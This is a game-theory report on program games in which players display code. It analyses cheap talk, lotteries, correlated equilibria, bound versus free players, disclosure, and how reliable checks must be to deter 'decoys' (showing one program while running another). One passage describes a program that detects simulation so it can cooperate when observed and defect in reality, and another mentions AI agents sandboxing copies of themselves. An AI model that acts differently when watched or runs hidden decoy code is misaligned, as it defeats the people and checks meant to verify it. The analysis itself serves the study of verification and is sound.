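A display of CliqueBot fails both tests. If the opponent believes the display, the player does better by defecting (4 instead of 3), so the display is not self-committing. A player who plans to defect also wants the opponent to believe the display (4 instead of 1), so it is not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about a spoken promise to cooperate.

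StagBot passes the first test because a player whose opponent believes the displayed code does best by hunting stag. It fails the second because a player who plans to hunt rabbits would still like its opponent to hunt stag, which raises the player's payoff from 7 to 8.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that failing the second test is enough to make talk useless. Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever it plans to do itself, so each will propose stag. Their agreement therefore conveys no information about what either will do. On this view, a player who sees StagBot displayed should be as unsure as before.

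Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting the hunters to choose stag. In 1988 Farrell had suggested that the answer depends on timing. He found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but thought the case was less clear if the message comes first, because a player who expects to be believed will then want to hunt stag.

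Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, turn this suggestion into a formal result. In their model one player talks, and the listener believes the speaker's message whenever all the messages the speaker could have sent are believable. Suppose the speaker talks before choosing a move. If the listener believes the message, both players will hunt whatever the speaker announced. The speaker therefore has no reason to break its word, so both "stag" and "rabbits" are believable, and it gets 9 by announcing "stag". Now suppose the speaker has secretly moved before talking. If it chose rabbits, it would gain by claiming to have chosen stag, so the listener can't rely on the claim. Talk then rules out none of the game's Nash equilibria.

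This is awkward for the disclosure game, where a player chooses the program it runs and the code it shows at the same time. Showing StagBot is then more like reporting a choice already made than announcing an intention. A player that published its code first and decided afterwards what to install would be easier to believe, even though it could still install a different program.

Experiments suggest that timing matters. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), students in Barcelona played ten rounds of stag hunt, with new pairings each round, and one player in each pair could send a written message about their move. Both players hunted stag in 86% of cases when senders wrote the message before choosing, 38% when senders chose first, and 16% without messages. Results varied so widely among the six groups in which senders chose first that their difference from the groups without messages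 wasn't significant on the most conservative statistical test. In a Prisoner's Dilemma run as a control, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but players cooperated only 10% of the time.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reported results closer to Aumann's prediction. Both players sent messages, as in the disclosure game. According to Charness, players announced the equivalent of stag 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. So the messages helped, but less than in Charness's main experiment, where only one player sent a message. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way messages, pairs reached the better equilibrium in 84% of cases.

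### Displays as a fair coin

Hunters at least agree on which equilibrium is better. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Farrell and Rabin's version has these payoffs:

| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat goes to the opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat goes to the fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris the prize fight. In a third equilibrium, each goes to its favourite with probability 2/3, and they miss each other so often that each gets an average payoff of only 2/3.

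Displays can settle the matter fairly through a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player displays a program containing the label "odd" or "even", chosen by tossing a coin. Both programs go to the opera if the labels match and to the fight if they differ:

| | Chris displays "odd" | Chris displays "even" |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat displays "odd"** | Opera | Fight |
| **Pat displays "even"** | Fight | Opera |

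Pat can't bias the result, because Chris's label matches Pat's half the time whichever label Pat displays. The same is true for Chris, so each averages 1.5. Using a decoy doesn't help either, because if the labels match, Pat expects Chris at the opera and would get 0 by going to the fight. The labels can't be lies, because they don't describe the running programs. More labels allow other odds. If each player picks 0, 1 or 2 at random and they go to the opera only when the sum is divisible by 3, they go there a third of the time.

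The lottery works because neither player sees the other's label before choosing their own. If Chris could see Pat's label first, Chris would always pick the opposite one and they would always go to the fight. Players who must send messages in turn need cryptography to prevent this. Pat can send an encrypted label that Pat can't later change, wait for Chris's label, and then reveal the key. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013) give a game in which players who talk in turn can achieve the payoffs of a fair lottery between two equilibria only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen had already shown that such functions are enough to implement any lottery over Nash equilibria.

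Farrell and Rabin, however, think players are more likely to argue for their own favourites than to agree to a fair lottery. Suppose each player displays the name of a venue. They go there if the names match, and otherwise play the third equilibrium. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each names its own favourite with probability 4/5. The names match only 32% of the time, and each player averages about 0.93, which is more than the third equilibrium's 2/3 but far below the lottery's 1.5. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987), Farrell also found that talk helped firms coordinate when deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

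### Displays as proposals

More rounds of talk give the players a chance to settle such a disagreement. Matthew Rabin showed in 1994 that, with enough rounds, every equilibrium he considers plausible gives each player at least what it would get in the other's favourite Nash equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin explain that the worst outcome for a player is to give up and let the other choose. In the Battle of the Sexes, this guarantees each player at least 1.

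The guarantee depends on what the players know about each other. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, explain that it holds under Rabin's *negotiated equilibrium*, in which players know each other's strategies apart from any randomisation. It fails under a weaker concept of Rabin's that allows players to hold mistaken beliefs. Santos obtained similar results to Rabin's for players who make announcements in turn.

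In the disclosure game the players exchange displays only once, so they can't bargain over several rounds. But a program can contain a fallback proposal to use if the players' first demands are incompatible. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, who study such programs, two people want to meet but prefer different times. The first gets 3 and the second 1 from meeting in slot 1, and these payoffs are reversed in slot 2. Slot 3 gives each 1, and they get nothing if they fail to meet. If their programs first demand different slots but both propose slot 3 as a fallback, they meet in slot 3.

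DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's actual code. This fallback would work without that assumption, because meeting in slot 3 is a Nash equilibrium. Once the displays lead both people to expect slot 3, neither gains by secretly going at another time. A fallback from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would fail, because each player could display code with that fallback while running code that defects.

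Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, call an equilibrium *communication-proof* if players who have already talked could not move together to a better equilibrium by talking again. In a stag hunt, the equilibrium where both players hunt rabbits fails this standard, because they could agree to hunt the stag instead. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, because the game has no other equilibrium.

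### Private messages and correlated equilibrium

Some games have better outcomes that no lottery over Nash equilibria can produce. Players need private information to reach them. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a pair of moves at random and tells each player only its own move, and no player ever gains by disobeying.

In Chicken, for example, each player either yields or dares. The table shows the payoffs used by Hubáček and colleagues and, in brackets, the probability that a mediator could assign to each pair of moves.

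| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 (1/2) | 2, 7 (1/4) |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 (1/4) | 0, 0 (0) |

A player told to dare knows the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and only 6 by disobeying. A player told to yield thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3 and dare with probability 1/3. It averages 14/3 (about 4.67) whether it yields or dares, so it has no reason to disobey. Overall, each player averages 5.25, while no lottery over Nash equilibria gives both players more than 14/3.

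The scheme works only if a player who is told to yield doesn't know what the other was told. Displays can't create this uncertainty, because both players see both displays. Private conversations can replace the mediator if there are at least four players, as *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) recounts. For two players, Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin proposed a cryptographic protocol in 2000. The players exchange encrypted messages and jointly compute the random draw, but each learns only its own move. The protocol assumes that neither has enough computing power to break the encryption.

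One player may learn its move first and, if it dislikes the result, stop before the other learns anything. Dodis and colleagues deter this by threatening the harshest available punishment, but a rational player might not carry it out, since doing so may also hurt that player. A threat to play a Nash equilibrium is credible because each player's move is then a best reply to the other's.

Hubáček and colleagues prove that players using cryptography can reach a correlated equilibrium's payoffs without empty threats only if, in some correlated equilibrium with those payoffs, each player expects at least as much as in its worst Nash equilibrium, whatever move it is told to make. The Chicken example meets this condition, since a player told to yield expects 14/3 and its worst Nash equilibrium gives it 2.

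In the proof, a player who receives a bad recommendation can show the other player everything it has seen just before the moves. The recommendation is then no longer secret, and if empty threats are ruled out, the two can only play some mixture of Nash equilibria, which gives the player at least as much as its worst Nash equilibrium. If the recommendation was worth less than that, the player gains by revealing it, and the scheme fails.

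Hubáček and colleagues also show that infinitely many games have a correlated equilibrium that both players prefer to any Nash equilibrium but can't reach in this way. They construct such games by giving each player an extra move. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use that move. This gives them slightly less than the correlated equilibrium does on average, but more than a player can expect after receiving a certain one of the correlated equilibrium's recommendations.

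In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a perfect mediator would achieve nothing. Suppose it recommends cooperation to both players with probability $a$, and cooperation to player 1 but defection to player 2 with probability $b$. For player 1 to obey when told to cooperate, its payoff from cooperating must be at least its payoff from defecting:

$$3a + 0b \ge 4a + 1b.$$

This simplifies to $a + b \le 0$, so both probabilities must be zero. The mediator can therefore never tell player 1 to cooperate, and the same argument applies to player 2, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

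## What if some players really are bound by the code they show?

In the disclosure game, every player can use a decoy, and everyone knows it. Suppose instead that some players can't. A *bound* player can run only the program it displays, while a *free* player can display one program and run another. If nobody can tell them apart, a display of CliqueBot may come from either, and whether cooperating is worthwhile depends on how common bound players are.

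The models of bound and free players below are original worked examples that use the standard payoffs. They don't come from a published paper.

### Can a display reveal who is bound?

Economists analyse such situations as *signalling games*. A sender knows its own *type* and chooses a message, and a receiver sees the message, but not the type, before acting. Here a player's type is whether it is bound or free, its message is the program it displays, and each player is both sender and receiver.

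In a *separating equilibrium*, different types send different messages, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same message, so the message doesn't change what the receiver believes. In Michael Spence's classic example, talented workers get an education to show employers that they are talented. This can separate them from less talented workers if studying is so much harder for the less talented that copying them isn't worth the effort.

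Free players can display any program as easily as bound players can. If displaying some program led others to cooperate with bound players, free players would display it too. They would gain more from it than bound players, because they could defect while the others cooperated. So in the Prisoner's Dilemma, bound players can't win cooperation by displaying a program that free players don't display.

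*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) points out that most theories of communication assume either that speakers can lie without penalty or that they can withhold information but not lie. A population of bound and free players contains both kinds of speaker. Kartik mentions a similar model by Ying Chen, in which the sender simply reports the truth with some probability. A bound player has more choice than Chen's honest sender, since it can choose which program to submit and may prefer one that openly defects.

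### The Prisoner's Dilemma with bound and free players

Let each player be bound with probability $q$, independently of the other, and let each player know only its own type. Suppose all players display CliqueBot. Bound players must then run it, while free players run "always defect".

A bound player meets another bound player with probability $q$ and gets 3. Otherwise it cooperates with a free player that defects, and gets 0. It therefore averages $3q$. Its alternative is to defect openly, by displaying and running "always defect". Other players' CliqueBots will then defect against it, as free players do anyway, so it gets 1. No other program earns more than 1 either, because any text except CliqueBot's has the same effect. A bound player should therefore submit CliqueBot only if

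$$3q \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A free player gets 4 against a bound player and 1 against another free player, so it averages

$$4q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 3q.$$

A free player has no reason to display anything but CliqueBot's text, since only that text makes bound players cooperate. When $q$ is at least 1/3, these choices form a pooling equilibrium in which bound players always cooperate and free players never do.

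With other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs the threshold is

$$q \ge \frac{P-S}{R-S} = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-P)}.$$

Here $P-S$ is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and $R-P$ is what it gains when both cooperate instead of defecting. In the standard payoffs, these are 1 and 2. The payoff for defecting alone, $T$, doesn't appear. A higher $T$ makes it more attractive to be free, but free players defect in any case, so $T$ doesn't affect whether a bound player should cooperate.

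A more cautious program doesn't lower the threshold. Suppose bound players submit a program that cooperates with its own copies only half the time. This halves what they lose to free players, but it also halves what they gain from each other, so they still need $q$ to be at least 1/3.

Even above the threshold, bound players may fail to cooperate if they don't expect each other to submit CliqueBot. When $q$ is 1/2, for example, a bound player gains from CliqueBot only if more than half of the other bound players submit it too. Everyone defecting is an equilibrium at every value of $q$, including 1, where the game is the ordinary program game.

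### Why it pays to be free

As long as bound players cooperate, a free player earns exactly 1 more than a bound one. But everyone's payoff depends on how many players are bound:

| Probability that a player is bound | Bound player's payoff | Free player's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Less than 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A bound player that secretly became free would gain 1, and its opponent would lose 3, whatever the opponent's type. If all players could secretly choose their type before the game, they would face another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would want to be free as long as anyone was still cooperating, so their choices would push $q$ below 1/3, and everyone would then get 1.

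Being bound helps a player only if others know about it. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, makes this point about people who blush when they lie. Blushing may embarrass them, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where others need to trust them. In the pooling equilibrium, bound players are like blushers whose faces nobody can see, because they can't deceive anyone but nobody trusts them more for it.

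### When only one side needs to be trusted

In many exchanges, one player moves first and must decide whether to trust the other or walk away. Suppose both get 1 if the first mover walks away. If it trusts the second mover, the second mover can honour that trust, which gives both 3, or betray it, which gives the first mover 0 and the second mover 4.

Suppose the second mover displays its program before the first mover decides, and is bound by that program with probability $q$. Whether bound or free, it displays a program that honours trust. Only a bound second mover will honour it, so the first mover gets $3q$ on average from trusting and 1 from walking away. The first mover should trust only if $q$ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

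The two games differ in who loses, though. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, free players lower the payoff of bound players, who sometimes cooperate with them. In the trust game, a bound second mover gets 3 whenever $q$ is at least 1/3, and the first mover bears the whole risk of meeting a free one. But if $q$ falls just below 1/3, the first mover walks away and a bound second mover gets 1, even though it would have honoured the trust.

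### Paying to prove that one is bound

Now suppose a bound player can prove its type to others at a cost $c$, and a free player can't produce such a proof at any price. (Imperfect checks, which sometimes pass a decoy or flag an honest program, need a separate analysis.)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let bound players submit a program that cooperates only with copies of itself whose owners have proved that they are bound. A bound player that buys the proof gets 3 against another bound player and 1 against a free player, since both then defect. After paying for the proof, it averages

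$$3q + 1(1-q) - c = 1 + 2q - c.$$

Without the proof it would get 1, because nobody would cooperate with it. Buying the proof is therefore worthwhile if $c \le 2q$. The proof is worth more when more players are bound, because it helps only against opponents who are willing to cooperate.

Bound players do better with proof than in the pooling equilibrium if $1 + 2q - c > 3q$, that is, if

$$c < 1 - q.$$

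The right-hand side is the amount that proof saves them. A CliqueBot loses 1 whenever it cooperates with a free player, which happens with probability $1-q$. The table shows a bound player's average payoff in three cases:

| Probability bound | Cost of proof | Payoff without proof | Payoff with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 (everyone defects) | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

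In the first case, proof makes cooperation possible even though there are too few bound players for pooling. In the last case, bound players would be better off if no program required proof, but once other programs require it, each bound player would rather lose 0.5 by proving its type than be refused cooperation. The option to prove one's type can therefore leave bound players worse off.

Free players lose when others demand proof, unless everyone would have defected anyway. With $q$ at 1/2 and $c$ at 1/4, a bound player's payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75, while a free player's falls from 2.5 to 1. The average falls from 2 to about 1.38, mainly because bound players no longer cooperate with free ones. But if players could choose their type, each would now do better by being bound, as long as $2q$ exceeded $c$. If this led everyone to become bound, each would get $3-c$, or 2.75 in the example.

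In the trust game, a second mover that proves it is bound gets $3-c$. If $q$ is below 1/3, the first mover won't trust it without proof, so proof is worthwhile as long as the cost $c$ is at most 2. If $q$ is above 1/3, the first mover may trust everyone, which makes proof unnecessary. Or it may insist on proof, which raises its own average payoff from $3q$ to $1+2q$ but leaves bound second movers with $3-c$ instead of 3.

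### When silence counts as bad news

If honest players can prove what they are, others may draw conclusions when a player doesn't. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because a buyer could count the apples later and enforce a guarantee.

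If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Economists call this argument *unravelling*. If sellers with different products all made the same statement, or all stayed silent, buyers would pay less than the best product was worth, so its seller would gain by stating its exact quality. The seller of the next best product would then have the same reason to do so, and so on until only the worst remained.

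The argument also suits a one-shot game, because the buyers need neither past experience of the seller nor any prospect of dealing with it again. They only have to ask why a seller with something good to report would keep quiet.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything withheld is as unfavourable as possible, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

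Applied to displayed code, the argument suggests that a player who could easily prove it was bound, and doesn't, is probably free. But in a program game, another player may be unable to act on this inference. Milgrom notes that there are Nash equilibria in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports. He rules these out with a stricter concept, *sequential equilibrium*, which requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every report. A program chosen in advance, however, can commit a player to ignoring proofs. If all bound players run the original CliqueBot, which compares texts and ignores proofs, a player gains nothing by proving its type, even if doing so takes no effort. The first mover in the trust game can take a proof into account because it decides after seeing it.

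Unravelling also requires the sender to gain something at each step. Grossman's seller gets a higher price for every extra apple. But a bound second mover in the trust game gets 3 as soon as the first mover thinks it is likely enough to be honest, and it gains nothing more by proving that it is bound. So if $q$ is 1/2, bound and free second movers may all stay silent, and the first mover may still trust them.

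### Why honest players may stay silent

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons why unravelling can fail. The simplest is that disclosure costs something. If proof costs more than 2 in the trust game, no bound second mover will buy it, so the first mover can't infer anything about type from a lack of proof. Grossman finds that when quality is too expensive to communicate or verify, and sellers have no substitute such as a warranty, good and bad products sell at the same price. A warranty differs from proof in that it makes the seller pay for a bad product, much as a penalty for deception would make players pay for using decoys.

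Another reason is that others may not know whether a player could have proved anything. Suppose $q$ is 0.6 in the trust game, but only half of the bound second movers can prove they are bound, and all of those do. Of every 100 second movers, 30 then prove that they are bound, 30 are bound but silent, and 40 are free and silent. The chance that a silent player is bound is 30/70, or about 43%. This is above 1/3, so the first mover should still trust silent players, and free players can pass as bound ones who have no proof. If more than two thirds of the bound second movers could prove their type, that chance would fall below 1/3. The first mover would then walk away from silent players, and the bound ones without proof would lose out along with the free ones.

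Milgrom's result is similarly limited, because it assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Someone who can inspect only part of a large program should likewise expect the owner to show the most reassuring part.

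However, unravelling may survive even if some lying is possible. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and can misreport it only within limits. In this model, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered.

Honest players may also stay silent because the evidence would reveal something they need to hide. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who want to hide some information because the receiver would use it against them. For instance, an employer who knew exactly what a worker would accept could offer no more than that. In some equilibria of this model, the sender is worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. The bound players who had to buy an expensive proof were in a similar position, although they were hurt by the proof's price rather than by what it revealed.

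DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about war from Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a division of some territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a weak army is likely enough, a strong country 2 ends up at war, which hurts both countries.

Country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors assess its army. But it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out where. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more from attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack while it thinks the two places are equally likely. After an inspection, it would know where to attack. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspections even though they would prove its army is strong, and the countries then fight.

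### Programs that disclose secrets conditionally

Country 2 wants to let inspectors see its army only if country 1 will use what it learns to make an acceptable offer rather than to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can remove the inefficiency. In their model, each player has private information, again called its type, and submits a device that reads the other players' devices. The device selects its owner's move and can disclose its owner's type to some, all or none of the other players.

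Their main theorem extends the folk theorem for program games to players with private information. A combination of payoffs is achievable in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition means that, for each player $j$, the other players have some punishment $\tau_{-j}$ such that every type $t_j$ of player $j$ gets at least as much from the agreed outcome as from its best reply to the punishment:

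$$x_j(t_j) \;\ge\; \max_{a_j}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_j\big(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(t_{-j}))\big) \,\big|\, t_j\big].$$

Here $x_j(t_j)$ is the agreed payoff, $a_j$ is a move by player $j$, $t$ lists all the players' types and $t_{-j}$ lists everyone's except $j$'s. The average is over the types that player $j$ doesn't know.

The proof adds disclosure to the matching argument behind the original folk theorem. If every player submits the agreed device, the players also disclose their types to each other. If one player submits something else, the others still share their types among themselves, but they punish the deviator and tell it nothing, because knowing their types might let it avoid the worst of the punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that earlier devices by Peters and Szentes supported fewer outcomes because they disclosed their owners' types unconditionally.

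The achievable outcomes include every Pareto-optimal one. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can't verify each other's types. Her equilibria must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by claiming to be a different type. In some bargaining problems, no Pareto-optimal outcome meets this condition. Verifiable disclosure removes the condition because players can't make false claims about their types.

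DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that doesn't depend on recognising an exact list of devices. Like Oesterheld's simulation-based program, it cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the others, where cooperating now means disclosing its owner's type and playing the agreed move. The programs share a source of randomness so that their simulations stop together. A deviator can gain at most

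$$\delta = \bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. If that payoff is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a deviator gains no more than about 0.08.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the programs no information about how deep in a chain of simulations they are, because a program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Such a program could deceive its opponents without a decoy, since the code they simulated would be the code that ran.

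#### What has to be verifiable

The theorem requires players to be able to verify each other's private information and devices. A player may disclose its type or keep it secret, but it can't disclose a false one. The devices must be verifiable because each player reads the others' devices to decide whether to disclose its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that showing a counterpart that the shared code really governs one's behaviour is an obstacle to using their program.

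Without that second guarantee, country 1 could exploit conditional disclosure by displaying the agreed device, waiting for country 2 to admit its inspectors, and then running a program that attacks the weak point. Verifying country 2's strength doesn't prevent this, because the false claim is about country 1's program.

Suppose country 1 is bound with probability $q$. Let $G$ be what country 2 gains from a peaceful settlement compared with war, and $L$ the cost of a sneak attack. Assume that a free country 1 attacks and otherwise leaves country 2 no better off than war would. Country 2 should then disclose only if $qG \ge (1-q)L$, or

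$$q \ge \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The threshold has the same form as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where $G$ was 2 and $L$ was 1. If country 2 would gain 2 from the settlement but lose 6 from the attack, country 1 must be bound with a probability of at least 3/4. The more a country could lose by revealing a secret, the surer it must be that the other side's code is genuine.

Sharing code can reveal its owner's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from that information, so that the player can show only the strategy. They also imagine AI agents placing copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside. The copies report only what their programs would do and disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else. This would protect the agents' private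 information, but an agent could still put a decoy in the box and run a different program outside it.

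## How reliable must a check be?

In the examples above, proof that a player was bound was perfect because no free player could produce it. A *check* is any test of whether the displayed program is the one running. Realistic checks miss some decoys and flag some honest programs. A check's *detection rate* $d$ is the probability that it flags a decoy, and its *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the probability that it flags an honest program. A perfect check has $d = 1$ and $f = 0$. How reliable a check must be depends on the payoffs, whether it covers both players, and whether anyone will act on an alarm.

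### Learning the truth some of the time

In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010), each player chooses a strategy that they can't change. The players then have a conversation, called *real talk*, in which each learns the other's true strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise learns nothing. Each player's strategy then determines their move based on what they learned. The strategy corresponds to a running program and the conversation to a check. Bachi and colleagues note that the conversation could equally be a leak or espionage.

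Their central strategy is called *nice_q*. It cooperates if it learns that the other player's strategy is also nice_q, and defects if it learns that the strategy is anything else. If it learns nothing, it cooperates with probability $q$. (This $q$ is unrelated to the share of bound players.)

With the standard payoffs, a player gets 1, plus 3 times the probability that its opponent cooperates, minus its own probability of cooperating. Two players with nice_q each cooperate with probability $p + (1-p)q$, so each averages

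$$1 + 2\,[\,p + (1-p)q\,].$$

The best alternative is to defect always. The opponent then cooperates only if it learns nothing, and even then only with probability $q$, so the defector averages $1 + 3(1-p)q$. Keeping to nice_q is therefore worthwhile if

$$2p \ge (1-p)\,q.$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives full cooperation, and the condition becomes $p \ge 1/3$. With other payoffs, full cooperation requires

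$$p \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

If $p$ is below 1/3, players who have learned nothing can't cooperate every time, because a player would then gain by defecting. The highest $q$ can be is $2p/(1-p)$, which makes each player cooperate with probability $3p$. If the two players learn the truth independently, both cooperate with probability $(3p)^2$. At $p = 0.2$, $q$ is 1/2, each player cooperates 60% of the time, and both cooperate 36% of the time. Each player's average payoff is 2.2. Bachi and colleagues prove that no other strategy produces more mutual cooperation in a symmetric equilibrium when the players learn independently. If the players learn the truth either together or not at all, the same strategies with the same $p$ produce mutual cooperation 40% of the time.

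The threshold of 1/3 also appeared in the population of bound and free players, but this is a coincidence of the standard payoffs. The formula there was $(P-S)/(R-S)$, without the temptation payoff $T$, because free players defected regardless. Here every player chooses whether to deceive, so the formula includes $T$. It omits $S$, the payoff for cooperating alone, because nobody cooperates alone when everyone cooperates.

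With some payoffs, there is no partial cooperation below the threshold. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1.2, mutual defection gives 1, defecting alone gives 1.4 and cooperating alone gives 0. Full cooperation is possible if $p$ is at least 1/2, but under the formulas of Bachi and colleagues, no cooperation is possible below that. A player that cooperates only some of the time will sometimes cooperate alone and get 1 less than from mutual defection, while mutual cooperation gives it only 0.2 more.

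More generally, any outcome that gives each player more than their threat point can be an equilibrium if $p$ is close enough to 1 and the players learn the truth together. When they learn it independently, better information never removes an equilibrium payoff.

These results assume that signals may be missing but are never false, so a player in this model can fail to recognise a defector but never mistakes an honest opponent for one. Bachi and colleagues state this assumption and do not analyse false signals.

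### What false alarms cost

The following calculation is original to this report and adds them. Suppose both players agree on a program that cooperates if the display it reads matches its own text and the check raises no alarm, and defects otherwise.

An honest player sets off a false alarm with probability $f$, so its opponent cooperates with probability $1-f$. It cooperates equally often itself, and averages $1 + 2(1-f)$, or $3-2f$. A player who displays the agreed program but always defects escapes detection with probability $1-d$, and averages $1 + 3(1-d)$, or $4-3d$. Honesty is the better choice if

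$$3d - 2f \ge 1.$$

| False-alarm rate | Lowest workable detection rate | Honest player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 3 |
| 10% | 40% | 2.8 |
| 25% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 67% | 2 |

A check can therefore miss more than half of all decoys and still make cooperation an equilibrium. But it must tell decoys from honest programs. If it flags both equally often, $d$ equals $f$, and the condition holds only if it flags every program, in which case everyone defects.

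When $f$ is zero the threshold is 1/3, as in the real-talk model, but the two models differ below it. At $d = 0.2$, the check supports no cooperation, whereas real talk still allows 36%. In real talk, a player sometimes gets confirmation that its opponent is honest, and can then cooperate more readily than when it has learned nothing. With a check that only raises alarms, the player can't tell these two cases apart. Cooperating less often doesn't help, because it reduces the rewards for honesty and deception in the same proportion.

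In this equilibrium every player is honest, so every alarm is false. The programs must defect on an alarm anyway, since a player would otherwise gain by deceiving. They needn't do so every time, however. If the agreed program defects after an alarm with probability $s$ and otherwise ignores it, honest players average $3-2fs$ and deceivers $4-3ds$. The smallest $s$ that still deters deception is

$$s = \frac{1}{3d-2f}.$$

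If a check has a detection rate $d$ of 80% and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 10%, the agreed program can ignore more than half of all alarms, which raises an honest player's payoff from 2.8 to about 2.91. With this adjustment, the payoff depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $f$, so a check that catches 40% of decoys and flags 5% of honest programs does just as well.

Players could also run a check twice and respond only if both runs raise an alarm. If the errors were independent, an 80% detection rate would fall to 64%, a 10% false alarm rate would fall to 1%, and honest players could average 2.99. But a decoy that gets past a check once may well get past it again for the same reason, and an honest program with an unusual feature may set off both alarms.

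### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar calculation about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasts *straightforward maximisers*, who do whatever benefits them most, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they take to be like themselves. If people could see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers would do better, because others would cooperate with them. Gauthier thought real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

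Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability $m$. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it mistakenly cooperates, and loses out, with probability $e$. With the standard payoffs, constrained maximisers average

$$1 + 2rm - (1-r)e,$$

and straightforward maximisers average $1 + 3re$. Constraint is therefore the better disposition if

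$$\frac{m}{e} \ge 1 + \frac{1}{2r}.$$

If half the population is constrained, mutual recognition must be at least twice as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth is constrained, it must be at least six times as likely. With Gauthier's own payoffs, which are less favourable to cooperation, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation when half the population is constrained.

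Gauthier's condition contains the previous one as a special case. An honest program passes the check with probability $1-f$, which corresponds to $m$, and a decoy passes with probability $1-d$, which corresponds to $e$. If everyone is honest, $r$ is 1 and his inequality reduces to $3d - 2f \ge 1$. His version also shows how the required detection rate rises as decoys become more common. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a detection rate of 40% is enough if everyone else is honest, but it must be 55% if half of them are and 85% if only a tenth are. A check that can preserve cooperation may therefore be too weak to establish it in a population of mostly decoys.

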